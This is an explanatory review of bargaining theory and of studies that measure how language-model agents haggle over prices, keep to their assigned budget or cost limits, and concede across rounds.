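# Strategic rationality and goal consistency of language models in multi-turn bargaining

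## What bargaining theory asks of a rational negotiator

In bargaining, two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. Economists built a formal theory of it in the second half of the twentieth century, with people, firms and unions in mind. Companies have since begun to hand the work to language models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that a system named FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. Anyone who delegates a negotiation to such a program needs to know whether it bargains as a rational party would, whether it holds out when the other side presses or deceives it, and whether it pursues the same goal from the first turn to the last. Answering these questions requires a standard of rational play, which bargaining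 theory supplies, though the standard is looser than one might expect.

### One sale, two limits

A seller needs at least $60 for a used bicycle, and a buyer can pay at most $100. These limits, the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay, are called reservation prices. Normally neither side knows the other's. Any price from $60 to $100 leaves both at least as well off as walking away. This range is called the bargaining zone, or zone of possible agreement. Its width, $40, is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. The price determines only how the surplus is divided. At $85, the seller gains $25, a surplus share of 62.5%, and the buyer gains $15.

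If the buyer's limit is instead $50, the bargaining zone is empty, because the two sides' gains add up to minus $10 at every price. At $55, for example, each side loses $5. The rational outcome is to walk away, but the seller knows only her own limit of $60, so she cannot tell at the outset whether she faces this buyer or the earlier one with the higher limit.

Bargaining theory's firmest requirement is individual rationality, the rule that a negotiator should not accept a deal worse than no deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, treat it as a minimum standard, so a negotiator who breaks it does not count as rational, however good the average result. But the rule only excludes prices below $60 and above $100, and doesn't favor any price in between.

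### When both sides know the limits

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to pick a single point in that range. He assumed two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. He set conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, without modelling the haggling itself: no other available deal is better for both; removing options that the two would not have chosen anyway does not change the outcome; and if the two positions are symmetric, the gains are equal. The only outcome that meets all the conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two gains. For the bicycle, that product is (p − 60)(100 − p), which peaks at p = $80, where each side gains $20.

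The equal split follows from the assumption of symmetry, the third condition, which Nash interpreted as equal bargaining skill. A seller who gets 62.5% therefore does not refute the theory, because the parties may not have been equally placed.

Unlike Nash's solution, Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model has players bargain in turns. Ray (2006) gives a compact account of it in *Binding Agreements I*. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed surplus. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. Each refusal delays agreement by one round, and a gain one round later is worth only a fraction d of the same gain now. Let x be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets x in the next round, which is worth d·x today. The current proposer therefore needs to offer only d·x and keeps 1 − d·x. Setting x = 1 − d·x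 gives x = 1/(1 + d).

With d = 0.9, the first mover takes 1/1.9, or 52.6%, of the surplus and the responder takes 47.4%. On the bicycle that is $21.05 against $18.95, so the price is $81.05 if the seller opens and $78.95 if the buyer does. Opening is worth about two dollars, but patience can be worth far more. When the discount factors differ, the first mover's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the first mover's factor and d₂ is the responder's. A seller with a factor of 0.9 who opens against a buyer with 0.8 takes 71.4% of the surplus.

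This answer is unique only because the model excludes empty threats. Ray points out that without this restriction, any split can be an equilibrium: if the seller insists on $95 in every round and the buyer believes her, neither has a reason to deviate. But a seller who expects to gain $35 in the next round should accept anything above $31.50 now, so she would not carry out a threat to refuse $34, and a rational buyer would ignore such a "final offer."

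As the players lose less from delay, the opener's advantage disappears and the split approaches one half. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that in general the outcome converges on Nash's solution, and that this also happens when the pressure to settle comes from a risk that talks collapse. The two approaches therefore support each other, but the prediction that the responder accepts the first offer without haggling is odd. That prediction also depends on the exact rules. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties play a further game against each other for as long as they disagree, and found that several equilibria can arise, some with delay even though the players are fully informed and rational.

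### When the limits are hidden

In real haggling, neither side knows the other's limit, or reservation price. Suppose that each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and that both parties submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise there is no trade. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed this game and showed that each side's equilibrium offer rises with its own limit. In the best-known equilibrium, the offers are linear. With the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a seller with limit s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with limit b bids 2b/3 + 1/12.

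The $60 seller therefore asks for $65, the $100 buyer bids $75, and the bicycle changes hands at $70. Both have shaded the truth, and both are right to. Against a buyer who follows this strategy, the seller faces bids spread evenly from $8.33 to $75, and her prospects before she sees the bid are these:

| Seller's ask | Chance of a deal | Average gain if there is a deal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
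| $60 | 22.5% | $3.75 | $0.84 |
| $65 | 15% | $7.50 | $1.13 |
| $70 | 7.5% | $11.25 | $0.84 |

An honest ask costs the seller as much as a greedy one. But shading also prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. Trade happens only if 2s/3 + 1/4 is no greater than 2b/3 + 1/12, which simplifies to b − s ≥ 1/4. The buyer's limit must therefore exceed the seller's by at least a quarter of the whole range, here $25. A buyer with a limit of $80 bids $61.67, which is below the seller's $65 ask, so they don't trade and the $20 surplus is lost.

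Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can rescue every such deal. Their theorem assumes a risk-neutral buyer and seller whose limits are drawn independently from overlapping ranges, with every value in each range possible. Under those conditions, no procedure can produce trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the good more, as long as taking part is voluntary and no outsider puts in money. "Voluntary" here means that each party, knowing its own limit, expects not to lose on average. Tests of language models usually apply a stricter rule, that no accepted price may lie beyond the limit.

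The theorem covers all procedures, including long conversations, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can imagine a mediator who asks both parties for their limits and plays their equilibrium strategies for them. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by departing from its original strategy, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which both parties report their limits truthfully.

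The proof in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) shows most clearly why truthful reporting and full efficiency cannot both be achieved without a subsidy. One way to make honesty the best policy for both sides is to give each the entire surplus. If the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100, the buyer pays $60 and the seller receives $100. Neither can gain by misreporting, but someone else has to supply the $40 difference. Fees could cover it, but then high-cost sellers and low-value buyers, who have the least to gain from trade, would lose by taking part. In the uniform example, the shortfall averages a sixth of the range, or about $16.67 per encounter.

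For that example, Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can achieve higher expected gains than the linear equilibrium of the sealed-offer game. Ausubel and colleagues report that this equilibrium achieves 84% of the possible gains, with 16% lost to private information. A larger share of deals is lost, because the deals that fail are the ones with small gains. Half of all encounters have a bargaining zone, but in 7 of every 32 encounters the zone is too narrow for trade, so about 44% of mutually beneficial deals do not happen.

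Two negotiators can miss a possible deal without either making a mistake, so a study's finding that models missed agreements does not by itself show that they bargained irrationally. Accepting a price beyond one's own limit, however, is a mistake for any negotiator who knows that limit.

The theorem does not apply when both sides know for certain that a zone exists. If they know that no seller needs more than $60 and every buyer can pay $70, a fixed price of $65 gets every deal done. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that money enters the parties' utility in a simple additive way and found that efficient trade is then possible in some cases. The sealed-offer game also requires the parties to walk away when their offers fail, a commitment that people rarely have. The $60 seller and the $80 buyer must do so even though their two slips show that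 a deal was available. In a conversation they could try again, but Ausubel and colleagues note that this does not remove the inefficiency, since the impossibility extends to bargaining over time, where the loss can take the form of delay.

Bargaining theory no longer gives a single prediction when the two sides exchange offers and counteroffers with hidden information. Ausubel and colleagues describe a "plethora of equilibria" in such games. Part of the reason is that the theory does not restrict what one side should conclude from a move it thought impossible. If the seller would take an unexpectedly generous offer as a sign of desperation, the buyer's fear of that inference can sustain many different prices in equilibrium. A researcher who wants an exact benchmark must fix the rules, the beliefs and the cost of delay in advance, as Liang and Xu did for a supply-chain contract.

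### Limits, surplus and closing

A rational negotiator should therefore respect its limit, capture as much of the surplus as it can, and close the deals that benefit both sides. Bergemann and colleagues organise their evaluation around these three requirements. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, apply the same requirements to a selling agent, which has to avoid selling below cost, capture surplus and still agree on a price with the buyer.

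When the bicycle seller raised her ask from $60 to $70, her average gain per deal tripled, but her chance of a deal fell to a third. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, write this trade-off as an identity in which expected gain equals the probability of a deal times the average gain per deal. A negotiator can fail on either factor, and expected gain alone is not enough to tell which. A negotiator with a high surplus share may be closing only the easiest cases.

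The goal of closing a deal conflicts most clearly with the goal of respecting one's limit when the zone of possible agreement is empty. The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, good or bad, so an agent that accepts every offer has a perfect deal rate. But if the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer can pay only $50, any agreement is a mistake by at least one side, and a lower deal rate is better. Zhang and colleagues therefore score feasible and infeasible negotiations separately and treat the ability to walk away as a separate skill. An agent can also be too cautious. If the same seller refuses everything under $70, she will never breach her limit, but she will turn away every buyer whose limit is between $60 and $70.

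Average gain can even rank a seller who breaks her limit above one who keeps to it. Suppose two sellers, each with a limit of $60 per bicycle, face nine buyers with a limit of $100 and one with a limit of $50. The first sells nine bicycles at $75 and walks away from the tenth buyer, for a total gain of $135. The second sells nine at $77 and the tenth at $50, for a total gain of $143. The second has the higher average gain, although she sold one bicycle at a loss. Bergemann and colleagues rule this out in theory by setting the utility of any deal beyond the limit at minus infinity. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for an owner, counts an agreement below the owner's limit as a breach of loyalty. Models with higher deal rates in that test also tended to represent their owners more faithfully, so the deal rate is informative, but it can't establish whether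 any particular deal was faithful to the owner.

### What it means to keep to a goal

All three demands concern how a negotiation ends, whereas goal consistency means keeping the same limits and priorities in every turn, in offers as well as in acceptances. Researchers cannot observe a model's goal directly, so they need forms of consistency that they can check in the record of the negotiation.

The most direct check compares each move with the assigned limit. If the bicycle seller offers $55 in her fourth message, but the buyer overlooks it and they settle at $70, the outcome is individually rational and the seller gains $10. Yet her $55 offer was below her limit, and she avoided a loss only because the buyer missed it. Looking only at final prices would miss this error. Bergemann and colleagues regard the ability to hold a numerical limit through many rounds of persuasion as a precondition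 for everything else they measure.

A further check compares a negotiator's offers with what it has privately said it wants. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, had models write a private note before each public message, listing the terms they would accept. If a seller's note puts the minimum at $70 and her next message offers $65, they count it as a lapse in internal faithfulness. They also asked each model what the other side would accept. A seller who believes the buyer would pay $90 but proposes $80 has given away $10 by her own estimate, which is a lapse in external faithfulness. Both measures compare one piece of a model's text with another. Agreement between note and offer is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the note may not have caused the offer. The measures also don't test whether the note states the right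 goal, so a seller whose note accepts $50 and who then offers $50 counts as faithful even if her goal called for a different minimum.

When a negotiation covers several issues, consistency also means trading them at the rates one's priorities imply. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and a table lists what each item is worth to each of them. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and Jack's hat is worth 2 to both. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives the pen, a toy and a knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill gave up the pen to get the hat, he would lose 8 points by his own valuations, and no belief about what Jack wants could justify that. Davidson and colleagues build their games in the same way, with a private payoff table and a weight for each issue, so an observer can compute how much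 each concession reduces the payoff of the party that makes it.

A rational negotiator can still change her offers. Suppose the bicycle seller thinks that the buyer's limit could be anything up to $100, and that he accepts any price within it. Her best single offer is $80, the price that maximises (p − 60)(100 − p). If he refuses, she learns that his limit is below $80, and her best offer falls to $70. After a second refusal it falls to $65. Her price has dropped twice, but her limit and her aim haven't changed. The calculation is more complicated if the buyer is shrewder, because he will refuse $80 if he foresees $70, but a refusal still gives her reason to lower her price. In the sequential models that Ausubel and colleagues survey, a refusal credibly signals a lower valuation and makes the seller willing to reduce her price, and a refused offer binds nobody. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining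 with Incomplete Information*, argued that parties who are unsure whether a trade is worthwhile have to convey some of their private information before they can agree.

Judging whether a changed offer is rational requires knowing whether the negotiator changed its belief about the other side or its goal. In Zhang and colleagues' formal model, the agent's reservation price is a fixed constraint, and the agent updates its belief about the counterparty every round. If a seller who needs at least $60 drops from $80 to $70 after a refusal, an updated belief about the buyer can explain the change. It can't explain a drop to $55 after a sad story, because no fact about the buyer can make $55 acceptable to that seller.

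Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether a negotiator should change its limit, because the limit can depend on facts. A used-car buyer who discovers that the frame is cracked should lower his limit, and the seller often knows things that affect what the car is worth to the buyer. Experiments mostly avoid this problem by assigning each model a limit and telling it that the number is final, so a model that changes its limit has clearly failed. But when an agent shops with its owner's money, someone has to decide beforehand which information from the other side may change the limit and how the agent should check that it is true.

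## Price haggling between two models

The simplest way to test a model as a negotiator is to give it a private limit and have it haggle with another model over the price of one item. Price is the only issue, so the agreed price determines how the two sides split the surplus and whether either breached its limit. But because the counterparty is also a model, a good result may only mean that the other side played badly. Xia, He and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, and their best-known result depended heavily on a weak counterparty.

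### Haggling over Amazon products

Xia and colleagues built a dataset, AmazonHistoryPrice, from the price histories of 930 popular Amazon products in 18 categories. Each product became one negotiation, with its highest recorded price as the public list price. Amazon's costs are private, so the researchers used the lowest recorded price as the seller's cost, reasoning that the deepest discount over many years comes close to it. The buyer's budget was 80% of the list price. Costs averaged 51% of the list price, so a typical $100 item had a bargaining zone from $51 to $80. In about 5% of the negotiations, the cost was above the budget, making them no-deal cases.

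In each turn, a model wrote a private thought, a message to the other side and one formal action: a price, a rejection, an acceptance or a decision to quit. The instructions told buyers to quit rather than exceed their budget, and sellers to quit rather than sell below cost. Fourteen models played both roles, always against ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version from late 2023). The scores are comparable because every model faced the same opponent, but they only measure skill against ChatGPT.

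Prices ran up to $4,500, so the researchers needed a common scale. They divided each side's gain by the distance between the two limits:

buyer's score = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

seller's score = (price − cost) / |budget − cost|

On the typical $100 item, the distance between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost is $29. A deal at $70 scores 0.34 for the buyer and 0.66 for the seller, which are their shares of the surplus. A deal at $90 scores −0.34 for the buyer, who is $10 over budget, and 1.34 for the seller, who has taken more than the whole surplus. If they make no deal, both score zero. The absolute value matters only in no-deal cases, where the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget. For example, if the cost is $90 and the budget is still $80, each side loses $5 on a sale at $85. Dividing by minus $10 would turn both losses into gains, whereas dividing by the absolute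 value gives each side −0.5.

All fourteen models had a negative total as buyers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came closest to breaking even, with −34 over the 851 negotiations that ended in a valid format. Alibaba's Qwen-7B had the lowest total, −753. High first bids were part of the problem. GPT-4's averaged 0.90 of its budget, and no model averaged less than 0.81. On the $100 item, a first bid at GPT-4's average would be $72, so even if the seller accepted at once, the buyer would get only $8 of the $29 surplus. One of the researchers played the buyer for 20 of the products, opened at 0.69 of the budget on average and captured 22% of the net surplus. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each captured about 3% on the same products.

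A high first bid reduces the buyer's gain, but the score turns negative only if the buyer exceeds its budget. In one transcript, Meta's Llama-2-70b had $31.99 to spend on a memory card that had cost the seller $14.99. It opened at $30, moved to $32, which was one cent over its limit, and then accepted $34.50, which it described in its private note as "a good compromise." Its offers had moved towards the middle of the two positions regardless of its budget. In another transcript, the same model had $323.99 for a monitor and opened at $350. The ChatGPT seller, whose cost was $237.99, rejected this bid and higher ones, wrongly noting each time that they were below its cost, and finally quit. The models failed to reach a deal despite an $86 bargaining zone because neither compared the prices correctly with its own limit.

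As the buyer, Qwen-7B mistook itself for the seller at the start of 99% of its negotiations, so its score is a poor measure of its bargaining ability.

The models did much better as sellers, and thirteen of the fourteen had positive totals. GPT-4 closed 98.87% of the feasible cases and 40.91% of the no-deal cases (18 of 44). The deal rate in no-deal cases doesn't show which side made the mistakes. GPT-4's total for these cases was +25, or about 1.4 per deal, and the two sides' scores in such a deal always add up to −1. The ChatGPT buyers must therefore have averaged about −2.4, so the losses came mainly from buyers who overspent. Mistral-7B closed 92% of its no-deal cases with a total of −43, so in its case the seller was losing money.

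The totals also give great weight to items with narrow margins. If the $100 item costs the seller $79 instead of $51, the distance between the limits is $1, and overspending by $10 scores −10, the same as making that mistake 29 times on the typical item. A few narrow-margin products can decide a model's total, so the total doesn't show how often the model broke its budget.

The buyer's budget also affects the result. Xia and colleagues reran Mistral-7B as a buyer with different budgets. Its total was −748 when the budget was 60% of the list price, −76 at 80%, and +124 when the budget equalled the list price. In the last case, the buyer can pay the full list price without a loss, so the budget hardly restricts which deals it can safely accept. The finding that models lose money as buyers therefore applies to buyers whose budget is below the list price.

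### A fixed rule for the buyer

Since high first bids looked like the main weakness, Xia and colleagues took pricing away from the model. In their method, OG-Narrator, a formula generates each offer and the language model only puts it into words. In turn t of at most T turns, the formula gives

price = (0.5 + 0.5 t/T) × budget

The buyer's bids follow a fixed schedule that the seller's messages cannot change. With an $80 budget, they start at $40 and climb in equal steps towards $80, and they never exceed the budget. The buyer accepts any ask at or below its next scheduled bid, and otherwise makes that bid.

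With the formula supplying the prices, the score of Yi-6B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI, rose from −123 to +1,799, and its deal rate in feasible cases rose from 27% to 83%. Phi-2, a Microsoft model specialised in basic Python programming, had no training for chat and on its own finished only 47 of the 930 negotiations in a valid format. With the formula, it scored +2,016, the highest of any model. The quality of the conversation evidently contributed little, since the model with the least training in conversation did best.

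The buyers' gains came largely at the ChatGPT seller's expense. The first bid is 40% of the list price and the average cost is 51% of it, so early bids on a typical item are below cost. A rational seller would wait. On the $100 item, the bid passes $51 a little over a quarter of the way through, and a seller who holds out to the end can get close to the full $80. The ChatGPT seller often accepted too early. Its total against Yi-6B fell from about +264 to about −1,111 once Yi-6B used the formula. The no-deal cases are the clearest evidence, because the buyer never exceeds its budget and any mistaken deal is therefore the seller's error. The seller agreed to a deal in 77% of these cases, each time below its cost.

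ChatGPT had looked like a competent seller until then because ordinary model buyers hardly tested it. When a buyer opens at $72 for an item that cost the seller $51, the seller has no losing price to refuse. The monitor transcript suggests that ChatGPT was already unreliable at comparing bids with its cost, and the formula's low opening bids exposed this. The same formula would be a poor strategy against a seller who makes the comparison correctly, because that seller could get a higher price by waiting.

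Narrow margins exaggerate the effect here too. On the typical item, the formula gives at most (80 − 40)/29, or 1.38. Yi-6B averaged 2.37 per feasible deal, so products with a much narrower gap between the limits must have supplied a large part of its total.

Xia and colleagues tested an arithmetic schedule with ordinary sentences around it, and didn't design any threats, false claims or emotional appeals. Bergemann and colleagues therefore overstate the study when they cite it for models' "susceptibility to adversarial tactics" that pressure them into irrational concessions. A seller giving way without such pressure is arguably more worrying, but the study doesn't show how models respond to deception.

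### Agents with a consumer's budget

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) uses five buyer budgets because a single budget can't test both whether a buyer keeps to a tight budget and whether it bargains hard with a generous one. The budgets are 120% of the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale price, and 80% of wholesale. The lowest budget leaves no price that both sides could accept.

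The products were electronics, vehicles and real estate with real retail prices. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale prices, which served as the sellers' costs. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both buyer and seller, against one another and against themselves. Every pairing bargained over 50 products at each of the five budgets, for up to 30 rounds.

No buyer went over budget when the budget was at least the retail price, but some often did when it was lower. Over all five settings, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in 11.8% of its negotiations and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. There was no overspending in two of the settings, so Qwen2.5-7B overspent about a fifth of the time in the other three. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an agent with a $500 budget that bought a $1,000 iPhone for $900.

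OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest ones as a seller. But as a buyer it went over budget in 2.7% of negotiations, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. As a seller, o3 sold below cost less often than GPT-4o-mini, in 0.5% of negotiations compared with 1.8%.

These percentages include some measurement error because the models wrote free text, and GPT-4o had to identify prices in the seller's messages and acceptances in the buyer's. If a buyer writes that it could perhaps stretch to $900 and GPT-4o labels this an acceptance, the study records a purchase that the buyer never made. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o was wrong.

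Generous budgets led to a different failure, in which some buyers paid more than the public retail price. In the transcripts the researchers examined, the seller typically asked for the budget early. The buyer disclosed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then moved its price towards that number. A buyer that pays 110% of the retail price on a budget of 120% has stayed within its limit but has still failed, because its owner asked for the lowest possible price and the public retail price was lower.

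Zhu and colleagues also report that average discounts shrank as budgets grew, by nearly nine percentage points from the lowest budget to the highest. They conclude that buyers with more money settle too early. Part of that gap, however, arises because tight budgets rule out small discounts. For example, the dataset includes a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale price of $21,596. A budget halfway between the two is about $24,296, so any purchase within it comes with a discount of at least 10%, however poorly the buyer bargains. Payments above retail are stronger evidence of weak bargaining, because budget limits cannot explain them.

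To measure the financial effect of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared 39 cases that seven pairings all completed. In the baseline pairing, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, and the discount averaged 6.1% off retail. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0% and the buyer paid 2.1% more. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller, the discount rose to 17.4% and the sale price fell by 14.1%.

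That last figure is a 14% fall in the price, although Stanford HAI describes it as a loss of profit. The seller's cost stays the same, so the profit falls by much more. The Camry's seller makes about $3,750 over wholesale at the baseline discount but only about $715 at a discount of 17.35%, a drop of 81%. The average sale across the 39 cases was worth about $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the dollar averages and the cases aren't typical of everyday shopping.

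The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's throughout the study. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. The sellers also differed in how they traded margin against sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per sale but made few sales, while GPT-3.5 sold often and earned little each time. GPT-4.1, a later model, balanced the two and made about 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. As a seller, o3 held its prices up but had a below-average deal rate at every budget level, the opposite of what it did a year later in a tournament at Yale.

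### The Yale tournament

In free conversation, it is often unclear whether a price is an offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues removed this ambiguity by having the models bargain through tool calls, which are structured commands that the software executes. One command makes a binding offer and another accepts or rejects it. Others send a message, look up the item's past prices or end the talks. A seller that writes it might consider $55 has made no offer until it issues the offer command. The Amazon test used formal actions for the same purpose, but many models of that time couldn't produce them reliably. With models that can, the record contains every offer and acceptance exactly, so no second model has to interpret the conversation.

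The five models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each played buyer and seller against all five, including itself, for 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The listings came from a catalogue of Craigslist advertisements and the 930 products of AmazonHistoryPrice. The seller posted a price, the buyer answered, and they had ten rounds to agree.

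The researchers drew sellers' costs at random from 60% to 90% of an item's lowest recorded price, and buyers' limits from 40% of that price to slightly above the highest recorded price. Of the 600 listings, 400 had a bargaining zone and 200 were no-deal cases. This makes it a much stronger test of whether models will walk away than the Amazon study, where only one case in twenty had no zone.

The models also had a lot of help from their instructions, which described the limit as a hard constraint and required the model to recall it and calculate its gain before every decision. The instructions also included advice to open aggressively, use precise numbers, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave when the terms were bad. A careful company might deploy models with similar instructions, but a consumer who types one sentence into an app should expect worse results.

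With this help, the models rarely broke their limits. When a bargaining zone existed, every model accepted a losing price less than 1% of the time. When none existed, buyers accepted one at most 0.4% of the time, while sellers' rates ranged from zero for o3 to 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% for GPT-4.1. Bergemann and colleagues infer that models systematically struggle with the seller's role when no deal is possible.

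Their figures for individual pairings support a narrower explanation. Each seller faced 1,000 no-deal cases, 200 with each buyer, so the percentages can be converted into counts. Sellers sold below cost 55 times, and the buyer was o3 in 50 of those cases. In 200 cases each against o3, GPT-4.1 made this error 23 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash 19 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7 times. None of the three made it with any other buyer. With the other buyers, sellers made five errors in 4,000 cases, which is no worse than the buyers' record. An average over several buyers can therefore make a seller look safe when it fails against one of them in about one in nine cases.

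It is less clear how o3 caused this. Bergemann and colleagues point to its aggressive anchoring, but in the feasible cases Gemini 2.5 Pro's first bids as a buyer were slightly more aggressive than o3's, and no seller sold to Gemini below cost in a no-deal case. The cause may be o3's later offers or its messages, which the study doesn't analyse. Zhang and colleagues avoid this kind of uncertainty in TERMS-Bench by scripting the counterparty.

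The models differed far more in the 400 feasible listings. The table gives each model's average over all five counterparties. The surplus shares cover completed deals within the bargaining zone, and the last column is the seller's first offer as a multiple of its cost.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as seller | First offer ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
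| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 2.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 2.14 |

o3 had the largest surplus share in each role and also the highest deal rate. In the sealed-offer game, where a refused offer ends the negotiation, a higher ask brings a larger gain but a smaller chance of a deal. With ten rounds, however, a seller can open high and come down later, so a high first offer does little to reduce the chance of a deal as long as the buyer keeps negotiating and the price reaches the buyer's limit in time.

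If the bicycle seller with a $60 limit opens like o3, at 3.04 times her limit, she asks $182. As a seller, o3 gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin over cost in each round, the fastest of the five models. At that rate, her next offers are $115, $85 and $71. If she opens like GPT-4.1, at 2.07 times her limit, she asks $124, and at GPT-4.1's average rate of 52%, her next offers are $91, $75 and $67. A buyer with a $100 limit who accepts the third offer pays $85 in the first case and $75 in the second. A buyer with an $80 limit can still buy from the o3-like seller one round later, for $71. The higher opening price raises every later offer, but the large concessions bring the price down to what buyers with lower limits can pay before the talks end.

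o3 was therefore only partly firm in its bargaining. As a seller, it opened with an extreme price but made large concessions. It was firmest as a buyer, conceding 47% of its remaining margin per round, the slowest rate of the five models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly the same seller's share in another way. It opened at almost the same multiple of cost as GPT-4.1, but it gave up only 43% of its remaining margin per round and negotiated for about seven rounds instead of six. Its share was 15 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's, but its deal rate was 3.5 points lower. Counting failed negotiations as zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 66.6% of the surplus per feasible case and GPT-4.1 captured 54.9%, so the gain from conceding more slowly outweighed the lost sales.

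As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other model, and had the smallest surplus share and the lowest deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a cautious profile that includes timid opening bids, but its first bids asked for larger discounts than those of GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3. That leaves its fast concessions and short negotiations, which averaged 5.7 rounds, as possible explanations. A buyer that moves almost to its limit within a few rounds has little left to offer, and if it then leaves early, it loses deals that a few more rounds might have produced.

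Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer when its limit was low, which usually means a narrow bargaining zone. It captured 17% of the surplus when its limit was in the lowest fifth of the buyers' limits and 30% when it was in the highest fifth. o3's share stayed between 44% and 50% in all five groups.

Sellers took more than half of the surplus in most pairings. Posting the first price probably helped them, but how much it helped depended on the model. In self-play, the seller took 51.5% of the surplus with DeepSeek-V3 and 67.7% with o3. As a seller against Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 took 88.4%. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, in which a seller uses successive offers to find out how much each buyer will pay and charges accordingly. The results fit this interpretation, but a seller who followed one fixed schedule of falling prices would also collect more from buyers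 who accept early.

The tournament can't establish that anchoring causes the better results, because the five models differ in many ways and the researchers didn't make any one model open high in some negotiations and low in others. Tone may matter as well. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents achieved better outcomes in a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations, in which participants from over 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can be pleasant while asking three times its cost. Instructions may not fully make up for a weaker model, however. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a trial market for books, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

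### From 2024 to 2026

Models did much better as buyers in the 2026 tournament than in the 2024 study, but the prompts, products, limits and counterparties also changed, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. In the 2024 study, every model had a negative total as a buyer, and GPT-4 reached a deal in only 38% of feasible cases. In the 2026 tournament, buyers closed between 86% and 98% of feasible cases and almost never overspent.

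The consumer-market study helps to separate these causes because it tested older and newer models in the same way. GPT-3.5 went over budget in 6.3% of negotiations and sold below cost in 5.8%. For GPT-4.1, which is about two years newer, the rates were 2.2% and 0.7%. Both had the same instructions, so this part of the improvement comes from the models themselves.

GPT-4.1 and o3 took part in both the consumer-market study and the Yale tournament. As a buyer, GPT-4.1 went over budget in 2.2% of negotiations in the consumer-market study and in 7 of 3,000 at Yale, about a tenth as often. o3's rate fell from 2.7% to 2 in 3,000, about a fortieth of the earlier rate. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the set-up. The most likely reasons are Yale's prescribed check before each decision and its binding offers, though the two studies also used different budgets and counterparties.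 GPT-4.1 did not improve as a seller. It sold below cost in 0.7% of negotiations in the earlier study and 0.8% at Yale, where it made nearly all of these errors against o3. The checklist seems to protect better against careless mistakes than against a strong counterparty.

The set-up also affected which models did well. In the consumer-market study, o3 as a seller held its price and lost sales. In the Yale study, where it was given advice on how to pace its concessions and a limit of ten rounds instead of thirty, it had the highest deal rate of all the sellers. A company that deploys o3 with different instructions can't count on the same success.

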